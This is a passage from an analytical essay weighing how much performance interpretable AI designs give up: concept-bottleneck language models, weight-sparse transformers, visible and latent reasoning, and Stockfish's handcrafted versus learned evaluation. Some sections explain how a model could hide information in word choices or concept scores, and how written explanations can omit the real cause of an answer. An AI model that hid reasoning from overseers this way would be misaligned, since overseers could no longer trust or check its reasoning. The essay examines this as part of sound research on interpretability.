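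To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's own concept estimates with the true labels, which can't carry a hidden code. They did this all the time at the start of training and half the time later on, then phased it out in the last stage because a model in use has no true labels.

When the finished model runs, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the final layer receives the same information as it would without the split. In the earlier inequality, this makes the restricted set R almost as large as the full set F, so there is no theoretical reason to expect much loss of accuracy. The remaining drawbacks are the computation the module uses and any disturbance from the extra training rules.

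### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same text. Two were autoregressive, meaning that they write one token after another, and two were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens block by block. Only one family of each kind had the concept module. This is a good design for measuring any loss in performance from the module, because the two families of each kind differ mainly in whether they have it.

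The team concludes that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. They say their evidence covers three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list span a factor of only about 52. Models without the module used 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and models with it used 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20, so the two kinds overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used far more, 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but it has no counterpart trained without concepts.

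These are the fitted values:

| Family | Loss exponent | Model-size exponent | Floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A fixed difference between exponents doesn't mean a fixed cost. The loss exponents come from a simple law with no floor, L = a · C^(−α). For the autoregressive pair, with a₀ for the ordinary models and a₁ for those with concepts, the compute multiplier k satisfies

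a₁ · (kC)^(−0.070) = a₀ · C^(−0.060), so k = (a₁/a₀)^(1/0.070) · C^(−0.143)

The multiplier therefore falls by about 28% each time computation grows tenfold, or by about 46% for the diffusion pair. Its size depends on a₀ and a₁, which the table of fitted values doesn't include. The exponents alone are equally compatible with a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 3 at the scales tested.

If the trend continued, models with concepts would soon need less computation than models without them. A multiplier of 2 at 10^20 FLOP would shrink to 0.78 for autoregressive models at Steerling-8B's scale, and to 0.35 for diffusion models, so a diffusion model with concepts would need about a third of the computation of one without. The fitted floors imply something similarly odd, that adding concepts eventually lowers the best achievable loss by about 0.7 nats. Both models in a pair predict the same text, and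 splitting up a hidden state can't make that text more predictable.

Madsen and colleagues say the exponents are probably too steep, and they give a sensible explanation. The fixed list of concepts takes up so much of a small model that small models with concepts do especially badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it will be at larger sizes. Their own check also suggests the exponents are too steep, since extending the simple law to Steerling-8B predicted a loss of about 2.25 nats and the actual loss was 2.72.

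This helps explain the favourable trend, but it also makes the runs less useful for predicting what happens at larger scales. The measured penalty combines an overhead that shrinks with size and whatever the model loses by having to organise itself around human concepts. Suppose, as an invented example, that between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP the multiplier for the overhead fell from 1.6 to 1.2, while the multiplier for the loss from using human concepts rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The measured penalty, which is their product, would fall from 1.76 to 1.56 even though the part that matters at large scale had risen.

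A scaling law that includes a floor on the loss did better, forecasting 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues present the error of 0.11 nats as a success, and it is respectable for a forecast so far beyond the data. But given their fitted floor of 1.94 nats and the range of exponents that Gundlach and colleagues cite for ordinary language models, 0.11 nats corresponds to a 2.7- to 5.2-fold difference in computation. The forecast also tests only whether the loss of a model with concepts is predictable, not how well the same model would have done without them.

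The shift in the size exponent could matter too. For the autoregressive pair, the best model size grows faster with computation when the model has concepts. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the ratio between the two best sizes would be about 1.9 times its starting value, and larger models need more computation for every forecast. This trend may also come from the fixed list of concepts. The fit is also sensitive to whether the team measures the loss before or after the last stage of training. For diffusion models with concepts, this choice moved the exponent between 0.574 and 0.686, a gap twice as large as the one between diffusion models with and without concepts.

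The runs are evidence against a large penalty that grows quickly, because a gap like the one between LSTMs and transformers would probably have shown up even in so short a range. They can't rule out a small penalty that grows slowly.

### Steerling-8B against its peers

The paper's best-known claim is that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. The comparison covers seven standard tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics.

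| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |

Steerling-8B scores 11% below the six other models' average of 57.8. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. It scores 17% below the average of the other four and 23% below OLMo 2. Against the same peers without Gemma, the gap grows from 10% to 26% after training to follow instructions, though the tests also changed and became harder.

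The concepts don't explain the whole gap. The peers had more computation, which should account for some of it. Madsen and colleagues also describe mistakes that had little to do with concepts. Their schedule hid too much of the text late in training, which caused the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to fall by about a quarter from its peak. Their training text also contained little mathematics or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage and raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4.

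But the same differences in data, design and amount of training prevent the comparison from showing that the concepts did little harm to performance. Any of them could hide a loss or create the appearance of one. LLaDA is perhaps the closest match, because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and it scores 10 points higher. Its extra computation and different data could explain that gap. A convincing test would compare Steerling-8B with a second version trained on the same text with the same schedule, but without the concept module.

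### How much of the prediction rests on the labels?

The team measures how much the concepts contribute by the absolute size of each part's contribution to a word's score. For Steerling-8B, 87.6% of the total comes from the known concepts, which have human labels, and the unknown concepts, more than 100,000 of which the model learned in training. The residual makes up the rest. Because the figure combines both kinds of concept, labelled concepts account for at most 87.6% of the total, and their share could be much smaller.

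The figure can also rise without the model relying more on human concepts. Training pushes the unknown part to copy whatever the labelled concepts leave out. As it gets better at this, information moves from the residual into the unknown part, and the measured contribution of "concepts" goes up. Madsen and colleagues found that this contribution grows with scale and conclude that larger models become easier to understand. Their other measures also improved, including how accurately the module detects labelled concepts, so the conclusion may be partly right. But a larger contribution from unlabelled concepts wouldn't help someone trying to understand the model.

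A small residual can still determine the outcome. Suppose a model is choosing between the words "safe" and "stolen", and concepts add 8 to the score of each. The residual adds 1.5 to "safe" and 0.5 to "stolen". By the team's measure, concepts supply 84% of the score for "safe" and 94% of the score for "stolen", but they don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to both. The residual alone gives "safe" a 73% chance and "stolen" a 27% chance.

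The most informative result about lost capability is a brief one from a smaller trial, in which Madsen and colleagues removed the residual so that every prediction had to go through the known and unknown parts. The model lost enough capability that they decided to keep the residual. This restriction was mild, because the unlabelled concepts were still available. Removing those too, leaving only the 33,732 labels, would come much closer to the restriction Karnofsky had in mind and would presumably reduce capability further.

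Changing a concept's strength by hand also helps show how much the model relies on it. The team added a concept's direction to the hidden states and had a language model judge, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly the text then expressed the concept. After the main training run, the average score rose from 0.03 to 1.07, so the directions had some effect. But about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the team added them. The writing also got worse, and asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and quality. Further training aimed at this problem raised the concept score to 1.25 and improved the writing slightly. The model needed special training to respond, which suggests that a label and an accurate detector weren't enough to make a concept a working part of the model.

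Even if a model scored perfectly on all these measures, most of the network would be unrestricted, because the concept module comes after the body. The body can represent the world in any way that helps it predict, and the reasoning behind a predicted word is finished before the module divides up the result. Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable", and they promise only that particular kinds of explanation will be accurate.

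The labels also describe what a passage is about rather than what is true. "The diamond is gone" and "nobody touched the diamond" could both activate a concept for theft. The vault's owner needs a variable that distinguishes them, and a larger library of topics wouldn't necessarily contain one. The competitiveness a model loses when it has to use labelled text topics is therefore weak evidence of how much a predictor would lose by having to keep track of the diamond in human terms.

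### The claim that the trade-off is unnecessary

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Guide Labs. It argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, and reports that language models built on its theory match equivalent opaque ones without compromising interpretability. This isn't fully independent support for Steerling-8B, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their manuscript.

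In their theory, a model must meet three requirements for a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to understand it. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person. The prediction must depend only on the concepts, so if the model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the prediction. And the model must combine concepts in ways the person can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

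The demands about meaning and prediction are close to the two conditions a concept restriction must meet to protect the vault's owner. Steerling-8B relaxes the demand about prediction, because its unlabelled concepts and residual can change the output while every labelled concept stays the same. It limits the length of explanations by using at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per prediction, though 160 is still a lot for a person to weigh.

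A model that strictly meets the demand about prediction, with only "cold" and "warm" as its concepts, still loses the 0.531 bits from the lock example. Better design can remove losses caused by a clumsy architecture or a poor training method, but this loss remains unless the vocabulary includes the relay or the information travels outside the vocabulary. Barbiero and colleagues allow for the second option by adding a residual model alongside the interpretable one, and they set conditions meant to keep it from corrupting the interpretable part. Those conditions could protect the meaning of the labelled concepts, but they wouldn't show the owner what information about her lock the residual model carries.

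## What does it cost to keep the whole computation readable?

Steerling-8B's concept module leaves most of the network unrestricted, but researchers have also tried restricting more of the computation. One method connects each neuron to only a few others, so that a person can trace how they affect one another. Another has a language model write out its intermediate steps in ordinary words when it works through a long problem.

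### Holding most of the weights at zero

A network's weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary "dense" network, almost no weights are zero, so a neuron may have thousands of connections, too many to follow by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights held at exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

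The method adds one operation to normal training. After each step of gradient descent, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts out dense, and in most runs the number of weights kept falls over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another.

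The models learned to predict Python code, and the team wrote 20 small tasks to test them. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The algorithm removes a node by freezing it at its average value. The team measures readability by the average number of edges in these circuits, and fewer edges means a more readable model.

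The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where it determines the prediction. The circuit still works when the rest of the network is frozen, and the model fails at the task without the circuit.

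A readable circuit can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. One model chose between closing one bracket and closing two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. When they tried long lists, the model closed only one bracket when two were needed. Similarly capable dense models, which nobody could read, made the same mistake.

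### What sparse wiring costs

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. For a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. One reason is that each nonzero weight can go in more places. Making the network ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) to the choice of where to put each one, though the number of connections to read stays the same.

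Other results give less reason to hope that scale will solve the problem. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This roughly fits the standard objection, since it suggests that some of what a model gains from further training is harder to read.

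The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. A developer whose computation grows fivefold a year would take about 2.9 to 4.3 years to make up that difference. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best dense models. One team member calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

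Much of this inefficiency may come from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. If a program multiplies whole blocks when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, nearly all the work is wasted. Better software could skip some of it, and Gao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't catch up, because it would have to route each weight separately. During training, the program also has to calculate possible updates for all the weights, including those at zero, to decide which ones to keep.

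A developer in a race would fall behind whether the extra compute was due to the hardware or to the model's concepts. But the cause matters when we use the figure as evidence. The multiplier of 100 to 1,000 measures how much more compute this form of sparsity takes on today's chips with today's training methods. It doesn't measure how much worse a model predicts when it has to use concepts people understand.

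A different kind of sparsity reduces efficiency much less, at least in a very small model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once, without making the weights sparse. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers but uses only eight per layer for each word. It predicted as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. It has nearly six times as many parameters as that dense model, not counting the layers that handle the vocabulary.

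To measure readability, the team had a language model describe a neuron from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model with the same loss. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different numbers of neurons and fitted this formula to their losses:

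L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is proportional to the number of neurons in a layer, and K is the number that can be active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but using about 2.3 times as many neurons brings it back down. The authors think larger language models might therefore become very sparse without predicting worse. But the formula sets no minimum loss, and children's stories contain few ideas that people would struggle to name.

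### Small circuits without human concepts

Sparse wiring can make a computation small enough to follow without making its concepts human. In the example of the vault's lock, a sparse network might have one neuron for the relay, with connections from two sensors and one to the forecast. Anyone could trace those three connections. But an owner who had never heard of relays would learn only that two readings combine into something that predicts a jam, and she would still have to work out what that something was.

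Limiting the number of connections can also discourage a model from learning human concepts. Recognising a diamond from any angle and in any light may take thousands of connections, so the limit counts against that concept just as it does against a complicated set of correlations that nobody could name. Developers who wanted human concepts would need another rule to favour them.

Many of the nodes that Gao and colleagues found match familiar ideas, such as how deeply a list is nested, though people designed Python and the team chose simple tasks. They picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day per circuit. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

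In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose short rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they put the weight back only in the places the rule picked out. The rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, putting the weight back everywhere else restored no more than 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text.

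In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that hadn't been used to write the rules. In a second sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse wiring clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights have no short description that passes the test. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. A rule can also describe when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does.

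Pruning may also produce a circuit simpler than the model's real computation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes an attempt to replicate the OpenAI results on three new tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them, and the advantage was weaker on the third. The paper also tests the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the right word more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

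Some nodes also changed meaning in the pruned circuit. One responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the pruned circuit. An owner who labelled nodes by studying only the pruned circuit would misread the full model. The ARC report's footnote about familiar nodes with new meanings describes this danger.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The examples used for pruning always contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits used this shortcut and almost always failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was still right 81% of the time.

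The author blames the pruning algorithm and doesn't think these results count against sparse training. The replication also removed nodes by setting them to zero, while the OpenAI team set them to average values, and this may have made the replication's circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse and dense models in the same way, so some of the difference in simplicity is probably real. But counting edges isn't enough to show that people can read what a model is doing.

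### The Visible Thoughts Project

Researchers can also leave a model's wiring unchanged and ask it to reason in human language. In her 2022 reply to Karnofsky, Cotra mentioned one such attempt, the Visible Thoughts Project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation. When MIRI (2021) announced the project, it hypothesised that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand and perhaps more capable, though greater capability wasn't the aim.

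MIRI chose text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already run these games moderately well. MIRI wanted people to write complete games and record what a dungeon master would be thinking at each step. In the sample game, zombies attack a school for magicians. The thoughts include facts the player doesn't know, such as who is shouting in the distance, and remarks about the plot, such as why the shout belongs in the opening scene.

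Each game was to have about 1,000 steps, with around 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that one game would run to 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for the next hundred, a total of $1.2 million.

MIRI planned to retrain a large language model on this data. The model would first predict the dungeon master's next thought from the game so far, then predict the next piece of the story from the game and that thought. The project would succeed if an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going, or change a thought and get a different story.

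MIRI closed the project in May 2024. It had hoped to create a useful new kind of training data and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that it did neither. Machine learning had also changed, so data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful in 2024. MIRI's account includes no results from the planned training, so the project provides no measurement of how visible thoughts affect performance.

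Meanwhile, other researchers had found that language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Each word takes one pass through the network, so writing more words gives the model more computation before it answers. The steps are readable, so in this case readability came with better performance. Readable reasoning could still become less competitive if models did even better with intermediate steps that aren't in words.

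### Reasoning without words

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how, in ordinary written reasoning, a model reduces its hidden state to a single word at each step, and that word becomes the next input. In latent reasoning, the model feeds back a list of numbers instead of a word.

The best-known early version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives equations for this family of models that amount to

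hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the network, and hₜ is the hidden state after t latent steps. g turns that hidden state into the next input, and may leave it unchanged. After a fixed number of steps, the model switches back to words to write its answer. Coconut's training starts with reasoning in words and replaces more and more of it with latent steps. A successor called CODI has the same model learn both kinds of reasoning and trains the latent version to imitate the written one.

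The usual argument for latent reasoning is that each step can carry more information. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as many. Suppose a model thinks a robber has a 40% chance of using the front door, 35% of using the roof and 25% of using a tunnel. If it writes "front door", the next step starts from that choice, while a vector could keep all three possibilities and their probabilities. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, credits Coconut with searching several lines of reasoning at once in this way. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) adds the objection that written reasoning limits a model to concepts that natural language can express, which is the limit someone who wants a readable model is trying to impose.

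But comparing 17 bits with 65,536 exaggerates the disadvantage of words. A vector's capacity is only an upper limit, and a network may use very little of it. Also, when a transformer produces a new word, its attention heads can read internal vectors it computed for earlier words, so it doesn't have to fit everything it has worked out into the text.

### Do vectors reason better?

Coconut's own results were mixed. Hao and colleagues tested a small model, GPT-2, on school maths problems and a logic puzzle that involves searching a network of made-up facts. The table also includes a model trained on examples with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed until the model answered without them.

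| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens | Logic accuracy | Logic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25 | 77.5% | 49 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8 | 97.0% | 14 |
| Written steps removed in training | 30.0% | 2 | 98.2% | 8 |

(The counts include the answer, and each latent step counts as one token.)

Reasoning in words worked better on the maths, but Coconut, which reasons in vectors, did much better on the logic. The model with no intermediate steps did as well as Coconut on the logic, though, so the improvement may have come from the training, which pushed both models to do more of the reasoning inside the network, rather than from the vectors. *The Weight of Silence*, which studies latent reasoning in chess, also argues that a model's weights matter more than its latent "scratchpad".

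These comparisons also didn't use equal amounts of computation. On the maths problems, Coconut took about a third as many steps as the model that wrote its reasoning out. More latent steps might or might not have improved its score. In 2025, the CODI paper reported that its method matched written reasoning on the same maths test, again using GPT-2, with reasoning about a third as long. That would be a real saving for a developer who runs a model many times, although GPT-2 is far smaller than today's leading models.

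More recently, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) also reported an advantage for vectors. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, they replaced the final vocabulary layer with a much smaller component while the model was reasoning. In tests on models with about 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, their method used less computation per step and increased how often at least one of several attempts was correct, for every number of attempts they tried.

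Some of that saving should shrink in larger models, because the vocabulary layer becomes a smaller part of the model. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the layer's parameter count is about 12% of the total for the 3-billion-parameter model, but only about 1.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The higher scores might hold in larger models, but a result from small models can't establish that.

Words also have some advantages in training. When a developer has examples of written reasoning, the model can learn from every word, and the computer can process all the words in parallel because the text already exists. In basic latent reasoning, each vector depends on the one before, so the model must compute them one after another. *SuperThoughts* (2026) points to the benefit of a training signal at every written step. It keeps this signal but roughly halves the number of steps, because its model combines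 two consecutive words into one input and predicts the next two words at each step. The predictions are still words that a person could read.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports that latent reasoning is more efficient for work that can be done in parallel, while written reasoning remains better on problems where a model can approximate the answer by random sampling. A model that writes its reasoning picks words partly at random, so repeated attempts explore different possibilities. But the basic form of latent reasoning always produces the same vectors for the same question.

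*Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes reasoning in tokens that come from a fixed list but don't form ordinary language. It suggests that this can give the same gains in efficiency as latent reasoning, which uses vectors. Each token carries no more bits than a word from a list of the same length. So if the proposal is right, much of the waste in written reasoning comes from grammar and repetition, and a vector's greater capacity matters less than it seems to.

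That would favor readable reasoning if terse human language saved nearly as much. But it would also mean that developers could make reasoning unreadable without adopting vectors, by letting the model develop its own code.

Evidence from small models suggests that reasoning in human language may take about three times as many steps on some tasks, but gives better answers on others. This penalty is far smaller than that of sparse wiring, but requiring human language is also a much weaker restriction.

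### Readable words and the model's own concepts

Written reasoning restricts what a model writes between the question and its answer, but not how its network represents the world. When MIRI announced Visible Thoughts, it acknowledged that how a model produced its thoughts internally was "left unconstrained". Madsen and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason that isn't tied to the computation behind the answer.

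In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone could understand every word of those explanations and still not know why the model chose its answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) warns that Coconut's latent steps, which are vectors, may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning either.

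Words can also carry information that isn't in their ordinary meaning, as the "cold" score did in the concept bottleneck. A model might write "the lock is cold" when the relay has charge and "the lock feels cold" when it doesn't, then use the difference to forecast a jam. Both sentences would be true, and the owner would notice nothing odd. A passage with ten such choices between two phrasings could carry ten bits of hidden information. Predictive loss doesn't discourage this code if it improves the model's predictions.

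Words matter more in long reasoning. In a transformer with 40 layers, the result of layer 30 can directly affect later words only through layers 31 to 40. To send that result through all 40 layers again, the model has to put it into a word. A calculation that needs many more than 40 layers in sequence must therefore pass some of its intermediate results through the text, though perhaps in a code. Feeding vectors back into the model instead of words removes this limit, so the model can reason at any length without writing anything. This makes its reasoning much harder to follow, even if its answers improve only slightly.

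For the reasoning that developers rely on, the situation in late 2025 was moderately good. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes current reasoning models' chains of thought as seemingly informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on them completely "a brittle strategy" that may stop working over time. This is a developer's general judgment, and it's almost a year old, which is a long time in this field.

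The SmartVault's owner would benefit from reading how a planner arrived at its plan. But the system's central predictor might forecast the camera's picture in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. A rule about written reasoning wouldn't affect that forecast, and the predictor could still represent the diamond in terms she doesn't share.

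## What happened where human-designed and learned predictors competed?

In chess and weather forecasting, people spent decades refining predictors built from human concepts before learned predictors overtook them on most measures. Both cases are useful evidence because people had time to build strong predictors, and anyone can count won games and check forecasts.

### Stockfish's two evaluations

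Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses moves by searching through possible moves and replies. At the end of each sequence, an evaluation scores how good the position is for one side. The evaluation is a kind of predictor, since an accurate score matches how the game would probably turn out.

Until 2020 the evaluation was a formula that people had written. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes it as a function of chess concepts that experts handcrafted and then adjusted by playing test games. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* lists terms for the king's safety, threatened pieces, the space a player controls, and passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn in a position to stop them. With the value of the pieces added, a much simplified version is

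evaluation = w₁ · material + w₂ · king safety + w₃ · pawn structure + w₄ · threats + w₅ · space

where each w is a weight. Anyone who knew chess could see which terms made a position score well.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs are basic facts such as which piece stands where. It learned from millions of positions, each paired with the score from a moderate-depth search. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. The search stayed the same, so the developers could compare the old and new evaluations inside one program.

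They measured the difference in Elo, the rating scale chess players use. A player with a lead of d points should score, counting a draw as half a win,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In 60,000 fast games, the network version led by 92.8 points, equivalent to scoring 63%. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, it led by 89.5. It led even though, according to a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), the network was slower than the old formula on most hardware. For that reason, the note says, Stockfish at first used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material.

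Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a larger gain for the first full release with the network, but that figure includes every other change since Stockfish 11. Stockfish's *Useful data* lists the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 as 174 to 217 points in very short games, depending on the openings. That is nearly as much as the previous four releases, which had no learned evaluation, gained in total (207 to 242 points).

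By 2023 the hand-written formula was roughly 250 Elo weaker than the network, and Stockfish still used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, inaccurate evaluation was enough. The developers then removed it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, a copy of their note, reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the removal lowered Stockfish's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. The formula made up about a quarter of the program's code, and its maintainers no longer thought it worth maintaining.

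### How much thinking time was the network worth?

An Elo lead can be converted into a factor of thinking time, much as an earlier section converted a gap in loss into a compute multiplier. If doubling a program's time adds g points, making up a deficit of d points takes

k = 2^(d/g)

times as long. Stockfish's developers found that eight times as much time added about 218 points in games that began with a minute on the clock, or 73 per doubling. For games that began with ten seconds, two of their other results together imply about 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

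| Deficit of the hand-written evaluation | k, ten-second games | k, one-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| 93 Elo (2020) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 250 Elo (2023) | 3.8 | 11 |

These figures are rough. The tests of extra time didn't compare the two evaluations, and the 93-point lead in ten-second games might be larger or smaller in longer ones.

Kaufman (2020), in *Progress of Stockfish in 6 days*, reported a more direct comparison. The network version, running on one processor thread, beat Stockfish 11 on seven threads by 90 points to 80. Judging by the project's tests of eight threads, running on seven threads is worth about five times as much thinking time. Another participant in the discussion accused Kaufman of hype and expected the advantage to shrink with more threads and longer games. Kaufman guessed that it would hold, but agreed that only a test could settle it. A single informal match isn't strong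 evidence for a factor of five, and the result also reflects any other changes made since Stockfish 11.

The factor can grow with the time available even when the programs stay the same. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. Both versions have a neural network, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of human concepts, but it is another case where a small test gives a lower factor than a larger one.

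Either way, the hand-written formula's disadvantage in 2020 was far smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty for sparse wiring. It was still enough to make the formula obsolete, because even a twofold advantage is a good reason to switch in a contest where players care only about strength.

### Alien concepts or better combinations?

The network's lead might come from better weights for the familiar terms, better ways of combining them, or concepts that no player has. These explanations have very different implications for restricting a world model to human concepts.

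Better weights alone probably don't explain the 93-point gain. Contributors had spent years testing small changes to the formula's weights over thousands of games, and each change added only a few points. If the right weights could have added 93 points, this testing would probably have found much of that gain.

Better combinations are much more plausible. With 30 concepts that are each either present or absent, a weighted sum needs 30 weights. Allowing every pair its own adjustment adds 435 more, and giving every possible combination its own value would take more than a billion. Programmers can write rules for some interactions, such as an exposed king mattering more when the opponent still has a queen. But nobody could write and test rules for thousands of them, whereas gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together. A network could therefore beat the formula by a wide margin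 while using only concepts that players would recognise. Schut and colleagues suspected something similar of AlphaZero, whose surprising plans often combined ideas that grandmasters already knew.

Training may also have favoured familiar concepts. Stockfish's first networks learned to predict the result of a search, and that search probably used the hand-written evaluation, since Stockfish had no network yet. If so, the networks partly learned the experts' formula applied several moves ahead, and could produce in one step a result that had previously required a search.

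More recent versions offer a different kind of evidence. When the developers removed the old formula, they noted that their hope of using it as a source of extra inputs for the network had come to nothing. Two years later they found a human idea that did help. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes new inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. Such relations between pieces are the raw material of the old formula's "threats" term. From the published results of the three qualifying tests, the gain works out at about 2 Elo in fast games, 4 in longer ones and 7 in very long ones. (Tests of this kind stop once the result looks clear enough, so the sizes are approximate.)

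Stockfish 18 included these inputs in a network trained on more than 100 billion positions. Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added features for pairs of pawns, which increased its strength, according to the release notes. So a human-chosen concept can still improve a learned evaluation, even with an enormous amount of data. The developers specify the relation between the pawns, and training determines how much it matters in each position.

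This doesn't show what the variables inside the network represent. A small network that must run millions of times a second may benefit from a ready-made input because it saves a step. A better experiment would give a network of the same speed only the old formula's terms and let it learn how to combine them. If that version recovered most of the 93 points, the advantage would come mostly from how the terms are combined. If it recovered few of them, the old terms must have left out something important, though players might easily learn it.

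### Equations and networks in weather forecasting

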